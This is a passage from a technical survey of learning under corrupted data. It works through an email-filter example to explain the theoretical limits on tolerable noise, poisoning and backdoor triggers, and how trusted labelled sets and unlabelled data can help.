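Nasty noise also undermines the routine safeguard of training several filters and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This safeguard works because the held-out examples are independent of the filters. A nasty attacker sees all the data before corrupting any of it, which removes that independence. Blanc and colleagues had to design a more careful procedure to raise a learner's probability of success.

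### Filters that toss a coin

The limits η/(1 − η) and 2η apply to filters that always give the same answer to the same email. When the labels on the bank notice are evenly split, a filter could instead toss a coin each time a notice arrives. It would misjudge half of the notices whichever candidate is correct, so its clean error in the two-message example would be 2.5% instead of 5%.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that even with such filters, no learner can guarantee an error below ½ × η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, which is half the limit for fixed rules. Their methods reached 6/7 of the fixed-rule limit with a manageable sample, but reached one half only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gave a method that gets arbitrarily close to one half with a manageable sample, proportional to d/ε², where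 ε is now the permitted excess over the optimum.

For each candidate rule, the method considers the case where that rule is correct and the clean examples are among those that agree with it. It then looks for one filter whose error on the clean examples would be low enough in every case, so it doesn't need to identify which examples are clean. Such a filter exists, and the learner can build it as a random mixture of majority votes, each among at most seven candidate rules.

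Under nasty noise, the gain depends on what the learner knows about the inputs. Halving τ in the conversion formula gives 1.5η, which Blanc proved is the best possible if the learner does not know the input distribution. If the learner knows the distribution, the limit is η. A large enough sample of clean unlabelled inputs can replace that knowledge.

The table gives the corruption rate at which a learner can no longer guarantee a clean error below 5%, even with unlimited data and computing time.

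| Type of corruption | Filter with fixed answers | Filter that may toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random or malicious label noise | 50% | 50% |
| Malicious noise | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Label poisoning | 2.5% | 5% |
| Nasty noise | 2.5% | 3.3%, or 5% with a known input distribution |

The gap between the columns comes from inputs that recur many times, such as the bank notice. If every email is different, a learner can toss the coin once for each possible email and keep the result, which gives a fixed filter with about the same error. Either way, a filter that lets through half of the fake bank notices has split the loss between two possible rules without recovering the correct one.

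### What assumptions about the inputs buy

Getting close to these limits can require searching through all the candidate rules. For halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, Kearns and Li's analysis gives an efficient method that works for any input distribution, but it tolerates malicious noise only at a rate of about ε/d, where d is now the number of features. For an email filter with 10,000 word features and a target error of 5%, that is one malicious email in 200,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

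For many years, researchers made little progress on raising the tolerable rate of malicious data, until they began to make assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. In 2005, Kalai and colleagues assumed that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Genuine examples then tend to lie far apart, so a learner can discard pairs that are too close together, which limits how much planted examples can reinforce one another. This raised the tolerable rate to about ε/d^(1/4), where d is the number of features. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) looks for directions in which the data varies too much and removes the most extreme examples. This method tolerates a rate of ε²/log(d/ε), which hardly depends on d.

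Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) proved in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* that a polynomial-time algorithm can tolerate a noise rate of order ε when the data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has mean zero, the same variance in every direction, and density exp(−ψ(x)) for a convex function ψ. It has a single peak and thin tails; suitably scaled normal distributions are the standard example. For some constant C, if ε is small enough and the noise rate is below Cε, the algorithm outputs with high probability a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin and whose clean error is at most ε.

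No method could tolerate more noise than this by more than a constant factor, even with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The assumption about the inputs makes learning fast, but it hardly changes how much corruption a learner can tolerate. The constant C may be small, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method can handle 4% noise when the target error is 5%.

The algorithm fits halfspaces with the hinge loss. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a weight vector w of length one, the loss on an example is

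max(0, 1 − y(w · x)/τ)

Here w · x is the distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and τ sets the scale. The loss on an example on the wrong side grows with its distance from the boundary. One planted example at a distance of 1,000τ adds about as much loss as 1,000 clean examples that lie exactly on the boundary. An attacker can therefore pull the boundary towards a bad position by putting all the planted examples far out on the wrong side. Minimising the hinge loss on all the data at once tolerates planted examples only up to a rate of about ε²/√d.

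Localisation reduces this leverage. In each round, the algorithm keeps only the examples in a narrow band around the current boundary. There is little left to learn outside the band, because all the halfspaces that are still plausible give nearly the same answers there. The algorithm then needs only a halfspace with a fairly small constant error rate inside the band. Since the band contains a small share of the inputs, this reduces the overall error by a constant factor. The algorithm then narrows the band and the scale τ and repeats. If each round halves the error, about five rounds are enough to reach 5%.

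Narrowing the band can raise the proportion of planted examples in it, because the attacker can put all of them inside. If the band holds a share b of the clean inputs, the ratio of planted to clean examples there can rise to about η/b. The last band holds a share of order ε, so the ratio there can reach about η/ε. With 0.5% noise and a final band that contains 5% of the mail, about one in eleven examples in the band may be planted. The method therefore tolerates a noise rate at most proportional to ε.

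A planted example can also lie inside the band but very far along it. It is close to the current boundary, but a slight rotation of the boundary changes its distance greatly, so its hinge loss can outweigh that of many clean examples. The algorithm handles such examples through outlier removal, using the fact that clean examples in the band vary little in the directions that matter for small rotations. Given a rough bound on this variance, it assigns each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted data stay within the bound in all of these directions, while most of the total weight remains. Suitable weights exist because giving clean examples weight 1 and planted ones weight 0 meets both conditions. The algorithm finds weights by solving a linear program and then minimises the weighted hinge loss.

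Planted examples that look like ordinary inputs may keep their full weight. They can still move the boundary in the wrong direction, but each has only a limited effect, and the clean examples in the band outnumber them.

Outlier removal uses only the inputs, so a learner can do it before requesting any labels. Shen and Zhang (2021) used this in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* to learn halfspaces that depend on only s of the d features. In each round, their algorithm discards inputs with an extremely large value in any feature, weights the rest, and requests labels only for a small sample drawn according to the weights. The number of labels grows roughly in proportion to s, and only with powers of the logarithm of d. The algorithm still tolerates a noise rate of order ε.

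A log-concave distribution describes much real email poorly, because that email arrives in clusters of near-identical messages. Outlier removal depends on knowing how clean data vary, so if genuine bank notices lie far from other mail, it may give them low weights and discard evidence that the filter needs.

### Worst cases and averages

The lower bounds show that no learner can guarantee a clean error below ε for the worst input distribution and the worst pair of candidate rules. In other cases, a dataset with 5% malicious noise can still produce a good filter. The attacker in the two-message example needs a candidate rule that blocks genuine bank notices but fits all the other mail. If every candidate that blocked genuine bank notices also blocked most invoices, the 476 planted notices couldn't make such a candidate look best, because it would disagree with thousands of correctly labelled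 invoices.

The upper bounds limit only average error, so a classifier can meet them and still fail badly on one kind of input. At 5% malicious noise, empirical risk minimisation guarantees a clean error of at most about 5.3%. If bank notices make up 5% of the mail, a filter that misclassifies all of them and nothing else meets this guarantee.

Attacking rarer messages takes fewer planted examples. If a certain kind of invoice makes up one email in 10,000, then ε is 0.01% and the Kearns and Li limit is also about 0.01%. A sample of 10,000 emails contains one genuine copy on average, and one planted copy with the opposite label cancels it. If the filter then gets these invoices wrong, its clean error hardly changes, but the company may lose a large payment. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies attackers who know the test input in advance and try to cause a mistake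 on that input alone. Defending against them calls for guarantees about single predictions.

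## How much does a small trusted set buy?

The limits on malicious and nasty noise came from rival rules that fit the same data equally well. Once half of the data is bad, an attacker can build a rival rule for all of the mail at once. Suppose that 5,000 of the company's 10,000 labelled emails are genuine and the attacker wrote the other 5,000. The attacker copies the mix of content in the genuine mail but labels it by a different rule, under which all newsletters are spam. Each half is consistent and could be some company's genuine mail. The dataset would be the same if the attacker had written the genuine half and the other half were genuine, so no learner can tell which half is real.

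The honest fraction, α, is the share of an untrusted dataset that comes from the clean distribution. At α = 25%, an attacker can fill the rest of the dataset with samples from three false distributions, each supplying as much data as the clean one. But a learner allowed to give four answers could still include the right one, and someone with a few reliable labels could then identify it.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this idea into two models of learning. In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, an efficient algorithm outputs at most m answers, at least one of which must be within error ε of the truth. In the semi-verified model, the learner sees n examples and a trusted set of k verified ones. An unknown subset of αn of the n examples comes from the clean distribution, and the rest may be anything. The name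 echoes semi-supervised learning, with untrusted examples in place of unlabelled ones. The untrusted examples are useful only if α is above zero, since otherwise the attacker could have written all of them.

### Choosing from a list

A method for one model gives a method for the other. To get from a list to a single answer, the learner tests the candidates on the trusted set. Suppose that a list-decoding method returns ten filters, one with a clean error of 5% and the rest with 25% or more. The company counts each filter's mistakes on k trusted emails and keeps a filter whose measured error is below 15%. This can fail only if some filter's measured error is off by at least ten percentage points in the wrong direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of that for any one filter is at most

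exp(−2k × 0.1²)

For ten filters, the total risk is at most ten times as large. This bound falls to 5% when k = ln(200)/0.02, or about 265 trusted emails. A hundred filters need about 380 emails and a million need about 840, because k grows only with the logarithm of the number of filters. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative here, and an exact binomial calculation for ten filters gives about 100 emails.

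The gap between the candidates matters far more than their number. If the second-best filter had a clean error of 7%, the threshold would have to be 6% and the same formula would give about 26,500 emails. (A wrong choice would then cost only two percentage points, so the company might not mind.)

Without the list, we would have to learn the filter from the trusted set alone. For a filter that adds up weights for d = 10,000 word features, that takes on the order of d/ε examples, or 200,000 at a target error of ε = 5%. The reduction from 200,000 to 265 is possible only if the list contains a good filter and the trusted emails played no part in producing the list.

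The opposite conversion turns a method that needs k trusted examples into one that needs none but outputs a list of candidate answers. The learner draws k examples at random from the untrusted data, runs the method as if they were trusted, adds the result to the list, and repeats. If a fraction α of the data is honest, all k examples are honest with probability α^k. With α = 10% and k = 3, that is one draw in a thousand, so 3,000 draws include at least one honest triple with 95% probability. The list has about (1/α)^k entries, which is manageable only for very small k.

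### Where the list comes from

The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues applies whenever each example i has a convex loss f_i(w), the penalty that the example assigns to parameters w. With a single w for all examples, extreme planted ones would have the same leverage as under the hinge loss. The algorithm instead gives every example its own parameters w_i and minimises

Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ tr(Y)

on the condition that every w_i lies inside an ellipse described by the matrix Y. The trace, tr(Y), is the sum of the squared half-axes of the ellipse, so the second term keeps the ellipse small and the w_i close together. The weights c_i start at 1. Planted examples can now influence the parameters of honest examples only by stretching the ellipse.

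To limit the stretching, the algorithm averages the parameters of at least αn/2 examples for each example i, choosing the average that gives i the lowest loss. It then compares that loss with the loss under i's own parameters, w_i. An honest example should have nearly the same loss under both, because there are αn honest examples like it. An isolated planted example has a much higher loss under the average, and the algorithm reduces its weight in proportion to the difference. The algorithm then solves the problem again, and stops once the trace is below a fixed multiple of 1/α.

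Honest examples lose some weight too, but Charikar and colleagues proved that the average loss among honest examples is at most half the average over the whole dataset. No example can lose more than its starting weight of 1, so the honest examples keep at least half of their total weight.

An attacker can avoid this penalty by planting a large group of similar examples, which form their own cluster. For losses that curve upwards strongly enough, the algorithm groups the w_i into clusters, runs again on each and outputs a list with one candidate per cluster. The attacker's cluster adds a candidate to this list but doesn't displace the honest one.

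The standard test problem is to estimate the mean of points with d coordinates. If the honest points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and there are at least d/α points in total, the algorithm outputs on the order of 1/α candidates, and one of them is within about

σ × √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean, up to a constant. According to *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020), the best possible error for a list of that length is of order σ/√α, so the algorithm loses only a logarithmic factor. The number of coordinates does not appear in the error. With 10,000 coordinates, a single honest point can lie about 100σ from the mean. If only 1% of the points are honest, σ/√α is 10σ.

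The 1/√α factor arises because a slice containing a fraction α of a distribution's points can have a mean about σ/√α from the overall mean. A learner that looks for a well-behaved cluster of the right size can't distinguish such a slice from a complete honest dataset. If the distribution has thin tails, the slice's mean can't be as far from the overall mean. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) reduced the error to order √log(1/α) for Gaussian data with σ = 1. At α = 1%, this is about 2 instead of 10, ignoring constant factors.

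For small α, that error is still too large to locate the mean well, and a perfect choice from the list cannot reduce it. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can. For Gaussian data with σ = 1, a list of

L = exp(C × log²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates, for some constant C, is enough to include one within any chosen ε of the mean, and no method can do it with a list of a smaller order in the exponent. To pick out the right candidate, the learner needs on the order of log(L)/ε² trusted points. With α = 25%, ε = 0.5 and all constants set to one, L is about 2,200 and the trusted set needs about 31 points. Estimating a mean with 10,000 coordinates to the same accuracy from trusted points alone would take about 40,000. However, the efficient version of the method also asks for at least exp(L) untrusted points, far more than any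 dataset could hold. What Chen and colleagues established is that the number of trusted points need not grow with the number of coordinates.

The general theorem guarantees much less for email filters. Charikar and colleagues applied it to linear classification with the logistic loss, a standard smooth penalty for wrong answers, and showed that one candidate's average loss exceeds the best possible by at most order 1/√α. Ignoring constants, this bound is at least 1, whereas a filter that gives every email a 50% chance of being spam has a loss of only ln 2, about 0.69. They called the bound "essentially vacuous". The worked example with ten filters therefore assumes that the short list contains a good classifier, which the theorem does not guarantee.

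### When most of the labellers are wrong

Labels from a crowd come with extra information, because the company knows who gave each label and can send the same email to several people. The majority can be wrong even without an attacker. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, mention a survey in which more than 60% of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It is Harrisburg.)

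Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found how many good raters such a crowd must contain. In their model there are n yes-or-no items, and each rater judges a random r of them. A share α of the raters are good, which means that each of their answers is wrong independently with probability p, below one half. The others may answer in any way and may coordinate. The learner also knows the true values of a few random items. With enough raters, it can recover nearly all the items if

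α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

The 2018 conference version of *A Data Prism* gives an example in which good raters make no mistakes and everyone judges four items. In that case, it is enough for more than 1/16 of the raters to be good. With ten items each, the threshold falls to 1/1,024. If good raters are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold for four items rises to 9.5%.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for four emails and good raters who make no errors. Four emails have 16 possible sets of answers, and more than 1/16 of the raters who saw these emails give the correct set. At most 15 sets can each be given by more than 1/16 of these raters, because the shares add up to 1. We can therefore rule out at least one set without ruling out the correct one. Doing this for every group of four emails leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, however many emails there are.

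The learner then uses the trusted items to choose between the solutions. In the simplest case, the data show only that every pair of emails has the same label, so either all are spam or none are, and one trusted email is enough to tell which. In general, the learner needs on the order of (r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε trusted items to get all but a fraction ε right with probability 1 − δ. With r = 4 items per rater and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 300, ignoring constant factors. The fast algorithm needs many more, roughly in proportion to 2^(2r)/ε.

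If exactly 1/16 of the raters are good, the bad raters can make the data worthless by dividing themselves equally among the 15 wrong sets of answers. Each of the 16 sets then gets 1/16 of the votes, whatever the truth is. More raters would not help, and the learner would learn only that item's answer from each trusted item.

Even above the threshold, some items may stay wrong. Suppose the data rule out only "all four are spam" in every group of four. Up to three emails anywhere in the set could then be spam, and a few hundred trusted items would probably miss them. The number of raters needed also grows as n^r, which is 10^16 for 10,000 emails (n) and four items per rater (r). A number nearly linear in n is enough if the bad raters' answers to a group of items cannot depend on which evaluations the company collected.

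### Using trusted labels to remove bad labellers

Meister and Valiant recover labels for a fixed list of items. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) wanted a rule for labeling new inputs, and let the learner choose which workers to ask about each input. Suppose workers are labeling emails, and 40% of them are always right while the other 60% collude. Sending each email to one random worker produces malicious label noise at a rate of up to 60%, which is too high to learn from because the limit is one half. But if each email goes to many workers, one trusted label can be enough to learn the rule.

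The learner shows an email to a random sample of workers and looks at the size of the majority. Ignoring sampling error, there are two cases:

- More than 60% agree. The colluders make up only 60% of the pool, so at least one reliable worker is in the majority, and the majority's answer is correct.
- At most 60% agree. At least 40% of the workers are then wrong, whichever answer is correct. The learner asks an expert for the true label and drops everyone who gave the other one.

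In the second case, the learner removes at least 40% of the pool and no reliable workers. Reliable workers then make up at least 40 of every 60 workers who remain, or two thirds. A majority vote is correct from then on, and colluders can avoid exposure only by answering correctly.

If the reliable share α is smaller, the learner repeats the step. Each trusted label lowers 1/α by at least one, so a share of 20% rises to at least 25%, then 33%, 50% and 100%. In this idealised count, four trusted labels are enough. Awasthi and colleagues proved a bound of 2/α, which is ten labels for a 20% share.

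Getting every label right by voting would still take more votes per email as the dataset grows. The algorithm keeps the average number of votes per email constant by learning three filters in turn. The second concentrates on emails that the first gets wrong, and the third on emails where the other two disagree. The final filter takes the majority vote of the three, and its error is at most ε if each of them has an error of at most √ε/2 on its own mix of emails. For a target error of 5%, each of the three can be wrong on about 11% of its mix.

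Perfect workers are rare, and pruning is harder without them because each trusted label may also remove honest people who slipped. Zeng and Shen allow honest workers to be wrong about any given email with probability up to η, as under Massart noise. The largest possible share of wrong answers to an email is then about

1 − (1 − η)α

and a larger majority must be correct. Their prune-and-label algorithm uses a stricter version of this threshold to allow for sampling error. When a majority falls short, the algorithm gets a trusted label, drops the workers who disagreed with it, and starts again with the smaller pool. Once honest workers make up 70% of the pool, it accepts every majority.

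Pruning works only if it removes bad workers faster than honest ones. The proof guarantees this when the honest workers' error rate, η, is below α/16, where α is the honest share of workers. If 80% of the workers are adversarial, the honest 20% must have an error rate below 1.25% on every email. With an error rate of 1%, the honest share is guaranteed to rise from 20% to 70% within about 40 restarts, so the company needs at most about 40 trusted labels, regardless of how many emails it has. Honest employees who misread 40% of newsletters would not meet the condition. The method also assumes that the company picks the emails, so an attacker can corrupt only the labels.

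### Trusted sets in deep learning

Neural networks usually learn from existing datasets, often with one label per image and no record of who gave it. With such datasets, researchers use trusted examples to estimate the noise, weight the untrusted examples, or correct their labels.

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used trusted data to estimate the noise matrix for loss correction. In the email example, the company would first train a network to predict the unreliable labels, then run it on the trusted spam. If the network gave the label "legitimate" an average probability of 12.5% on these messages, the estimated flip rate for spam would be 12.5%. Trusted emails therefore remove the ambiguity that noisy labels alone can leave, though a single matrix still can't describe errors concentrated in newsletters.

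Reweighting needs no model of the noise. MW-Net (2019) trains a small second network to weight each untrusted example so that a classifier trained with those weights does well on the trusted set. A low weight makes the classifier ignore a wrong label but does not supply the right one.

*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) tries to correct the unreliable labels. A correction function could learn from examples that have both a wrong label and a right one, but the trusted images have only right ones. The method therefore gives the classifier an extra output that learns to predict the unreliable labels. For each trusted image, this output simulates the label the image would probably have received in the untrusted set. A small network then learns to predict the true label from the simulated label and the classifier's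 internal representation of the image.

The method next applies this network to the untrusted images and trains the classifier on the corrected labels. A better classifier produces better descriptions, so the method refits the correction network every few rounds. To stop one bad correction from spreading, it mixes the newest labels with all earlier versions, including the original labels. It chooses the proportions that give the lowest loss on a fifth of the trusted set, held out for this purpose. With ideal proportions, the mixture's expected loss is no higher than that of the best single version of the labels.

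Lin and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 5,000 trusted images and 45,000 others. The table shows the percentage of test images each classifier got right at the end of training when the noise rate was 60%. FasTEN is a method from 2022 that estimates a noise matrix during training.

| Method | Flips to any class | Flips to a similar class | Instance-dependent flips |
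|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the noisy labels | 59.9 | 70.2 | 39.7 |
| Reweighting (MW-Net) | 57.0 | 61.7 | 52.4 |
| Noise matrix (FasTEN) | 70.0 | 85.7 | 61.9 |
| Closed-loop correction | 84.6 | 93.0 | 85.2 |

The middle column covers a case close to the symmetry problem, in which 60% of the images in a class carry the label of one similar class. The majority label is therefore wrong, and only outside evidence can show this. Both methods that model how labels go wrong do well in this case, while reweighting does worse than plain training.

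A company could get part of the gain by using its trusted set only to decide when to stop training. With flips to any class, plain training peaked at 82.5% and then declined as the network memorised wrong labels. Closed-loop correction peaked at 85.5%, so stopping plain training at the right time might come within a few points of it. With instance-dependent flips, however, plain training never exceeded 68.5%, so even well-timed stopping would leave a gap of about 17 points.

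A larger trusted set helps, but with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues cut the trusted set from 5,000 images to 1,000, or ten per class. With 40% instance-dependent noise, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.4%, while plain training reached 40.1%. Mixing old and new labels helps most when trusted data is scarce. With 60% flips to any class and 1,000 trusted images, accuracy was 43.5% with mixing and 21.5% without it. With 5,000 trusted images, it was 50.7% with mixing and 47.1% without it.

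Clothing1M has real label errors, because its labels come from tags on shopping websites. Plain training reached 69.2% accuracy. Closed-loop correction reached 78.2% with a tenth of the available trusted images, and using all of them added only two more points, for 80.2%. None of these experiments included an attacker.

### Inputs that the trusted set does not contain

A random trusted set contains each kind of input about as often as the clean distribution does. If a kind of input makes up a share q of natural data, k trusted examples include none of it with probability

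(1 − q)^k

Some backdoor triggers are strings or patterns that occasionally occur in natural data. Suppose one genuine email in 100,000 contains the trigger. The probability that none of 1,000 trusted emails contains it is 0.99999^1000, or about 99%. If none does, a filter with the backdoor and a filter without it can give identical answers on the whole trusted set, so the set cannot rule out the backdoor.

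| Share of natural data | Chance that 1,000 trusted examples contain none | Trusted examples for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 |

One triggered email would not be enough to expose the backdoor either, because a filter with a clean error of 5% makes about 15,000 mistakes on 300,000 emails, and the mistake on the triggered email would look like any other. Choosing from a list of filters would not help, because a backdoored filter's clean error may be only 0.001 percentage points higher than that of an otherwise identical filter.

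Label correction has the same weakness. A correction network that was not trained on any triggered email with its true label has no direct evidence of how to correct the planted ones. The company could check suspicious emails instead of random ones, but it would need some idea of what makes an email suspicious. Some backdoor defences use clean samples as a starting point for such a search. An attacker can also pick a trigger that never occurs in genuine mail, such as a random string of forty characters, so that a trusted set drawn from genuine mail will contain no triggered email, however large it is.

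## What can unlabelled data add when the labels are wrong?

A trusted set of 1,000 emails will probably miss a string that occurs in one genuine email in 100,000. The company's 490,000 unlabelled emails should contain it about five times. Unlabelled data is easier to collect in the amounts needed to cover rare inputs, and with enough of it a learner can estimate the distribution of inputs almost exactly: which kinds of email exist, how common each is and which resemble one another.

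The distribution of inputs doesn't show which kinds of email are spam. Swapping the meanings of "spam" and "legitimate" would leave every unlabelled email unchanged. A learner therefore needs outside knowledge to connect the inputs to the labels. Suppose that the mail falls into two clusters, one for each class, containing 40% and 60% of the emails. If the company knows from another source that 40% of its mail is spam, it can identify the smaller cluster as spam without any labels. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) built an extreme case in which the input distribution completely determines the best classifier. Mey and Loog (2019) explain in their survey of the theory, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, that a learner with knowledge of this connection makes no avoidable errors, however few labels it has.

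### Labels that only name the clusters

In 1995, Castelli and Cover studied a learner with the best possible unlabelled data. The learner knows the exact shape and size of two clusters, and that one is spam and the other legitimate mail, but not which is which. As Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, the problem then reduces to a simple test between two hypotheses, with each labelled email as evidence for one or the other.

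Suppose the clusters overlap a little, and an email labelled "spam" belongs to cluster 1 with probability 90%. The label is nine times as likely if cluster 1 is the spam cluster, so three such labels give odds of 729 to 1 that it is. If a fault flips 30% of the labels at random, each label is only 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9, times as likely, and it takes ten to reach the same odds. The random flips don't bias the result, and the probability of mixing up the two clusters still falls exponentially with the number of labels. According to Mey and Loog, without strong assumptions a learner's error approaches the best possible at the much slower rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of labels.

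Naming the clusters is harder with more classes. If the company sorts its mail into ten folders and each folder matches one cluster, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign the names. *On semi-supervised learning* (2018) repeats Zhu's remark that, ideally, one labelled example per cluster is enough. But a random sample of emails may include several from one cluster and none from another. With ten equally sized clusters, it takes about 29 labelled emails on average to get at least one from each.

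Dan and colleagues proved that the number of labels grows in much the same way, as K log K for K classes, when the clusters only roughly match the classes. Their simpler method takes a majority vote in each of K equally likely regions. All the names are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels satisfies

n ≥ K ln(K/δ) × (1 + 18/Δ²)

Δ is the smallest difference in any region between the share of emails in the right class and the share in the next most common class. For ten pure regions (Δ = 1) and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1,000 labels, so its constants are larger than necessary. With two classes, random label flips at rate η multiply Δ by 1 − 2η, so the last term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², as in Angluin and Laird's theorem.

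Even perfect knowledge of the inputs can't remove this factor. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, cite a lower bound by Gentile and Helmbold for a learner that knows the input distribution. The candidate rules answer "spam" when an email's score falls in any of up to d intervals. To reach a clean error of ε under random label noise, the learner needs at least on the order of

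2d log(1/ε) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

labels. At 30% noise the factor is about 6, and at 40% it is 25.

### Ten clusters and 500 labels

Suppose the company's 500,000 emails fall into ten equal clusters, each entirely spam or entirely legitimate. The company uses only 500 labels, 50 from each cluster, and gives every email in a cluster the majority label among those 50.

A fault flips each label with probability 30%. A cluster can get the wrong name only if at least 25 of its 50 labels are wrong, when the expected number is 15. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

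exp(−2 × 50 × 0.2²) = e⁻⁴ ≈ 1.8%

and an exact calculation gives about 0.2%. The filter's expected clean error is therefore below 2%, although 30% of its labels are wrong.

Suppose that the labels are correct until an attacker changes 26 of the 500 (5.2%), all in one cluster. That cluster then has 26 wrong labels and 24 correct ones, so all 50,000 of its emails are misclassified, about 1,900 for each changed label, and the clean error is 10%. The clusters give no protection here. As with label poisoning in general, the fraction of labels the attacker needs to change is just over half the resulting error rate.

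Random label errors can also reduce the number of labels an attacker needs to change. After 30% of the labels are flipped at random, a cluster has about 35 correct labels on average, and the attacker needs to change only 11 of them, or 2.2% of all the labels.

More labels help against the fault but not against the attacker. With 200 labels per cluster, the bound on the probability of a wrong name falls to e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, but the attacker still needs to corrupt only 101 of the 2,000 labels, about 5%.

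When careless staff mislabel one kind of email, whether clustering can correct the errors depends on the size of the clusters. In the earlier example, the staff mislabelled 500 of 625 newsletters. If newsletters form their own cluster, its majority label is "spam", and every unlabelled newsletter gets that wrong label. But if they belong to one large cluster with the other 5,375 legitimate emails, only 500 of its 6,000 labels are wrong, and the majority vote corrects them all. Clustering can therefore correct concentrated errors if the clusters extend well beyond the affected region without mixing the two classes. Expansion bounds make a similar idea precise for neural networks. This also assumes that the attacker can't add unlabelled emails, which could blur the gaps between clusters.

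### Without clusters

Ben-David and colleagues asked how much unlabelled data helps if the learner assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs. They gave their learner the exact input distribution, which is more than any set of unlabelled emails can provide.

Their simplest case is a filter that scores each email for suspicious content and blocks everything above a threshold. With correct labels, a learner without unlabelled data can set the threshold at the highest-scoring legitimate email in its sample. It needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels. A learner that knows the input distribution can look at the gap between that email and the lowest-scoring spam, and place the threshold so that half of the mail in the gap lies on each side. It needs at most

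(ln(1/δ) + ln 2) / (2ε)

labels. With ε = δ = 5%, the two figures are 60 and 37. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for small ε and δ, no method can reduce the number of labels by much more than half.

Any smooth distribution of scores can be rescaled so that all scores are equally common, and a threshold on the old scale is still a threshold on the new one. All smooth distributions are therefore equally hard to learn from, and knowing which one applies does not help locate the threshold.

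Unlabelled data helps no more when the labels are noisy than when they are clean. To get within ε of the best threshold's error, a learner needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels, whether or not it knows how the inputs are distributed. In the hard cases used in the proof, each label is flipped with the same probability, just below one half.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, for any set of candidate rules, unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt and colleagues, 2013) proved a slightly weaker version for correct labels and candidate rules with finite VC dimension. The constant can still be large. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) found a reduction by a factor of order log n when each rule reads just one of n yes-or-no features. The same paper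 found no reduction when every possible rule is a candidate, because a labelled email then carries no information about any other email, and knowing which other emails exist doesn't help.

The conjecture fails when the VC dimension is infinite. Darnstädt and colleagues' counterexample can be adapted to email filters with an infinite list of words. Each candidate filter blocks emails that contain one particular word, except for one filter that blocks nothing. Unlabelled emails show which words hardly ever occur. Filters based on those words behave almost exactly like the one that blocks nothing, so the learner can drop them and choose among the few that remain. Without unlabelled emails, no finite number of labels is enough for every such distribution.

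Dropping near-duplicate rules also works with noisy labels, but the gain may be modest. With a million candidate rules, 40% noise and ε = δ = 0.05, Angluin and Laird's formula gives a requirement of about 350,000 examples. If unlabelled emails show that only 100 of the rules differ noticeably, the requirement falls to about 166,000. It falls no further because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, and the noise still multiplies it by 25.

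Whether the inputs carry information about the labels may depend on which causes which. Mey and Loog summarise an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that the distribution of inputs is uninformative about the label when the input causes the label, but can be informative when the label causes the input. A fraudster's intention shapes the text of a phishing email, so clusters in the text may well match the intention. If "spam" instead means any email that breaks the company's content rules, the text determines the label, and the clusters need not match the rules.

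Clusters can mislead a learner even when each class forms a single cluster. Many methods place the boundary where inputs are sparsest, but Ben-David and colleagues gave examples in which that is the wrong place. If the scores of spam and legitimate mail follow two bell curves of different widths, a boundary at the sparsest point between them can give an error about a quarter higher than the best boundary. In a more extreme example, the error doubles. Two equal bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart merge into a single peak, and the best boundary runs through the top of it. In such cases a learner can do better by ignoring the unlabelled emails. There is also no general safeguard. Krijthe and Loog showed in 2018 that, for a broad family of methods, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled data for which the semi-supervised classifier does worse on that data than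 the supervised one.

Savings in labels are much larger in research on test-time perturbations. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, proved that unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed from n to a constant, for arbitrarily large n. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, reached comparable bounds with a simpler method. Both results address a different problem from wrong labels, because the attacker alters emails only after training, and the training examples are uncorrupted draws from the distribution on which the filter will be tested. Attias and colleagues note that unlabelled data brings no such saving in ordinary learning.

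### Knowing the input distribution under attack

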